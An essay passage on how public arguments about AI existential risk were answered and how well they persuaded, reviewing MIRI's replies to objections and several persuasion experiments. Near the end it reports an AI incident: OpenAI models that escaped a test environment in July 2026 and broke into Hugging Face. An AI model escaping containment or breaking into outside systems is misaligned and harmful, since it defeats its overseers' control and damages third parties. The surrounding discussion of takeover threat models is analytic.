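On MetaFilter, koeselitz argued that a sum of calculations cannot amount to awareness. A shorter version of this argument later appeared as the question whether AIs are "just math". MIRI's *Aren’t AIs “just math”?* replies that people are "just biochemistry" in the same sense, and includes a joke picture with advice for anyone attacked by a tiger to remember that the tiger is only atoms and chemical reactions. This reply addresses whether a machine can affect the world, but koeselitz was asking whether it could think. MIRI also answers objections that would have made little sense in 2014, such as that AI only predicts the next word or can only parrot what people have written.

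The tone on consciousness has softened. The Future of Life Institute had listed it among the misconceptions. MIRI's *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* calls it "a separate topic" and distinguishes real understanding, self-awareness and felt experience. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be extremely good at modelling itself, but guesses that it will not need experiences, just as a robot arm does not need blood. MIRI also addresses people who might care about the machine, as well as those who fear it, by saying that worrying about the welfare of AI systems is not silly and that it becomes less sure every year that they have no experiences.

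Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the hopes that AI would be moral, or would want people as trading partners, in the book itself. MIRI calls the remaining reasons for optimism "hopes and copes" and says that two answers cover many of them: people are almost never the most efficient means to an end, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. MIRI also refers readers to the book for an explanation of how an AI "stuck inside a computer" could threaten anyone.

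### Talking down to readers

"Copes" is slang for comforting stories that people tell themselves, so readers who look up their own objection see it labeled a cope before they reach MIRI's answer. Muehlhauser had filed critics under "confusion", and Russell put remarks by well-known AI researchers in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Russell also suspected that researchers who called superhuman AI impossible were mainly defending their tribe. He may have been right about some of them, but explaining why people hold a view doesn't show it is false. Cantor had lost Rebecca Friedman as a reader by seeming to talk down to her.

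Another complaint is that prepared answers address the weakest version of an objection. Loosemore, in his dispute with Armstrong, called four of the ten myths straw men. That is unfair as a description of the public, since lay readers did worry about film robots and assume that great intelligence would bring good morals. The complaint is more reasonable when applied to the views of critics who had thought harder about the subject.

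Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, yet they survive only as long as we allow it. His reply refutes the claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't address Hanson's stronger argument, which starts from a similar idea and concludes only that no machine is likely to leap suddenly ahead.

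In its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, mentions the extensive online answers but finds the central claim unproven. That claim depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People who understand the argument still disagree about all three.

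## Did answering the objections change readers' minds?

By 2016 several long explanations of AI risk were aimed at the same readers, and Scott Alexander compared them in an experiment on Slate Star Codex readers. More than 3,000 people took part that September, and he published the outcome in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*.

### An extra half a point

Each reader got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk: the first part of Urban's, a draft of Alexander's FAQ, and one each by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. It served as a control, to show how people would answer after a long essay unrelated to AI. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about one reader in ten was fairly sure who had written theirs. Seventy per cent of readers finished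 their essay.

Alexander's main question, chosen in advance, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" Readers answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose by 0.5. It rose by 0.8 among the thousand or so who were only a little familiar with the subject, though Alexander did not think this was clearly different from the overall rise. The essays on AI raised concern significantly more than the control did, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

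The four essays on AI did not differ significantly in their effect on readers. Urban told a story and Alexander answered a sceptic's objections one at a time, so the results don't suggest that answering objections works better than storytelling. Alexander noticed that his FAQ was somewhat under-represented among readers whose concern rose by three points or more.

He also asked about separate steps of the argument.

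| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers most doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century and that takeoff would be very fast. Bostrom's argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. If we treat the other four ratings as probabilities, which is crude with a ten-point scale, and multiply them, the chance that all four claims are true rises from 18 to 21 per cent.

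The essays emphasized different steps of the argument, but none was clearly better than the others at raising readers' answers on any particular step. Alexander suspected that people who became more worried in general raised all their answers together. If so, readers were partly reacting to the conclusion and adjusting their answers on the steps to fit it, and a good reply to one objection may persuade readers less than its author hopes.

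People who believed the steps of the argument were not always concerned, either. Four people gave the maximum rating to the claims that human-level AI would arrive this century, that it would be hostile and that it would win, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. One commenter suggested that they expected somebody to prevent the disaster, since the question about hostility had assumed that nobody tried. Another imagined that they accepted the world would be destroyed and did not care.

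### A friendly audience

These were Alexander's own readers, and most already knew the debate. The effect could have been smaller than it would be among other lay readers, because his readers had heard the arguments before, or larger, because they liked and trusted him.

A reader called suntzuanime pointed out that anyone given an essay on AI risk could see its purpose and might raise their answer out of politeness. Alexander had asked only half of the participants for their views beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier answer to change, and both halves gave similar results. This addresses the effect of giving a view beforehand, but not politeness. The control essay doesn't address politeness either, because it was about simulations and its readers did not feel that Alexander was hoping for a particular answer about AI. suntzuanime wondered whether the result would hold if someone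 "less beloved" ran the experiment.

Another reader, Danielfrank, noticed that 3,627 people had taken the first survey and only 2,347 the second, and suspected that those who disliked the subject had dropped out. Alexander replied that the half-point rise occurred within the first survey, so dropouts could not explain it. He was right, but the figure for one month later does depend on who took the second survey.

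Some objections persisted through the month. In the comments under Alexander's *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Robert L made the familiar argument that hostility comes from evolution, so an AI need not have it. Shieldfoss replied that a snake eats mice even though nobody would call it hostile.

### Tests on other people

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, and Nathan Young tested short arguments on the American public in 2024. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes their four online polls, which had about 570 participants. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the probability again.

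In the main poll, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was also third worst at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. Much of the movement in such polls must be noise.

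The first of the four polls bears most directly on whether discussing objections helps. Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Only 40 people took part in the first poll, but its result is a problem for anyone who writes lists of myths, because such a list can introduce readers to objections they had never thought of. One commenter suggested printing a reply under each counterargument to see whether that cancelled the effect.

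The argument that experts are worried did worst. The same commenter plausibly attributed this to its mention of experts giving extinction a 5 per cent chance. The average participant had started at 24 per cent, so the experts' estimate may have been reassuring. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, followed by those about AI as a dangerous new agent.

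Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a much more encouraging result from a pilot study of 100 people, 20 of them friends and family. After reading for about three minutes, 79 per cent said they were more concerned. But Wilson asked them how the text had affected their concern, which makes people more likely to report an effect. Grace and Young instead asked for an estimate twice and compared the two. Wilson also had no control text. Of the four explanations tested, the one closest to Bostrom's, about literal goals and instrumental convergence, scored lowest, and a story about gradually losing control scored highest, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

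News reports also seem to raise concern, at least for a short time. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a test from April 2023 in which 350 Americans each read or watched one of seven items about extinction from AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, the smallest average rise in concern was 0.7 points, for a Fox News video, and the largest was 1.5 points, for items from The Economist and CNN. The Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, thought that trusted outlets were more persuasive. That may be true, but only 50 people saw each item, and the items also differed in content. There was no control group to show how much of the rise came from asking the question twice.

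### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he had written with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

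The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The rise looks large because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could move only by a whole range at a time. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. How much people changed their answers depended on how much they already knew.

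| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers were not simply catching up with people who were already more worried. Alexander found no clear difference of this kind in 2016, perhaps because so few of his readers were real newcomers. The "expert" result is based on two people.

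Kestin collected objections from colleagues and put them to Soares, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, whereas they fell in Grace and Young's first poll, where nobody answered the counterarguments. We would expect this difference if answering objections helps, but the two studies differ in almost every other way.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Respondents had just heard the speaker make his case and might have felt some pressure to agree. They also had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their estimates.

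### What exactly changes?

People may become gloomier about AI in general without accepting the specific claims about losing control. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results did not show whether they had become more likely to believe that people could lose control of AI, for example by being unable to turn it off. The questions about control were different before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

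In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues gave another 718 people ordinary articles about AI that either did or did not describe models in human terms, such as saying they "think". The wording made little difference to readers' opinions. Removing such language, which sceptics often complain about, would probably not change many minds, at least after a single reading.

Critics of the warnings worried that talk of extinction would distract people from harm that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and fake videos. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in America and Britain. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none.

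Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

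These are the best-designed of the later studies, with control groups, thousands of participants and hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the studies do not settle whether talk of extinction diverts research money or government attention.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. A campaign that focused on these priorities could win support for regulating AI without persuading anyone of Bostrom's argument.

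### The same objections ten years later

Yudkowsky and Soares's book brought the argument to new readers in September 2025, and readers raised many of the old objections again. Under Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, one reader wrote of computers, "They ALWAYS follow the software the devs have told them to execute." serif had made the same objection on MetaFilter in 2014. Another reader replied that Stockfish, a chess program, also only follows its programming, yet it beats the world's best player.

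Commenters on the newsletter Understanding AI made several more of the old objections that autumn. One wrote, "There is no caring. It is a machine." Another mocked the idea that people would be too stupid to notice a hostile AI and turn off the electricity. A third complained that the machine in these stories is dumb enough to misunderstand its goals but smart enough to wipe us out, much as From Bklyn had about Turry. When someone listed sentience and free will among the steps to malevolence, someone else replied that bubonic plague had neither.

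The hope that a superintelligence would be wise and therefore kind seems to have faded, although the evidence is only two comment threads. The argument that nobody could build such powerful systems seems to have faded too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalled people telling him in effect that AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power and make the systems a thousand times bigger. Companies have since acquired that much computing power.

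Chatbots gave readers new objections. Some Understanding AI commenters pointed out that a model does nothing until someone types a request, and that different computers may answer successive messages, so there is no lasting machine to make plans. Another commenter replied that a single request can set an agent working indefinitely. That reply has become stronger as agents have taken on longer tasks.

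Money has also become a bigger part of the argument. In 2015 Evans suspected safety charities of frightening people to attract donations, and by 2025 readers suspected the AI companies of doing the same to attract investors. One commenter thought the danger was smaller because customers can switch between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and can use one model to check another. Another asked whether a superintelligence would have to spend a decade getting planning permission for its power stations.

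On Astral Codex Ten, one reader doubted that intelligence brings power, since the cleverest people do not run the world. Others argued that America and China would cheat on any treaty to limit AI. The treaty objection would have made little sense in 2015, when Armstrong was denying that anyone wanted to stop AI research. It concerns whether a halt is possible, so someone who fully accepts Bostrom's argument can still make it.

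Commenters were still raising the same objections in 2025, but most of them probably had not commented in 2014, and many may never have seen an answer. The repetition therefore does not show that the answers failed. Some readers who had seen the answers were tired of them. One Astral Codex Ten reader complained that people from MIRI respond to every point with "Actually we already had this argument and you lost".

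Answers could still change what readers were arguing about. The Understanding AI commenter who insisted that machines do not care about anything went on to agree that specifying goals is hard, and predicted many small malfunctions instead of one final disaster. The other side then asked whether everyone who builds such a machine would be careful enough. They still disagreed, but about engineering rather than whether a machine can care.

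Some readers changed their minds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, the blogger cipher reported being won over by the authors, despite having objected to the book's simple arguments after 49 pages and still having criticisms at the end.

### Arguments and events

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay that cites the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, predicted that frightening incidents could change the public debate. Its author was "looking forward to" the next one, but the essay also warned that people worried about AI could easily waste the opportunity.

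The OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 caused a much bigger scare because they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ingram writes in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* that the models had been on the internet for some time before anyone noticed.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran that summer to test messages about AI. Participants reacted to a script, which in July supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and found that catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to participants,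 many of whom were horrified.

The comparison is suggestive, and it fits Grace and Young's finding that expert opinion was the weakest argument. But Engagious did not publish the size of the change, and it had also altered other parts of the script. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films, including *Terminator*.

Most participants had not heard of the break-in before and were persuaded by someone's explanation of it. This was therefore also an argument, but it used a real event where the earlier script had used famous names. The event was also open to interpretation. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, called it a wake-up call, although he is a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Willison (2026) linked to a commentary whose title asked whether it was the first runaway AI agent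 "or a very bad marketing stunt".

Some evidence suggests a wider effect. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, in a question that doesn't mention AI. The share who named AI, robots or computers rose from 7 per cent to 12 per cent in April 2023 and 15 per cent a year later. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that it was 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent after the summer of 2026. The Observatory credits faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents, but the book and the campaigns around it were reaching people during the same months. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online panel, so the title overstates what the survey shows about the public as a whole.

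Using AI seems to have done less to make people worry, since concern in YouGov's polls hardly changed while chatbots became common. Personal experience can even make a warning less persuasive. Engagious found that the claim that AI makes people dumber did not persuade people who used it, because they did not think it was happening to them, though they were ready to believe it about children.

Nobody has yet measured how much more persuasive an event makes an argument. A researcher could do so by giving one randomly chosen group a script with the break-in and another the same script without it, then asking both groups for their views again a month later.
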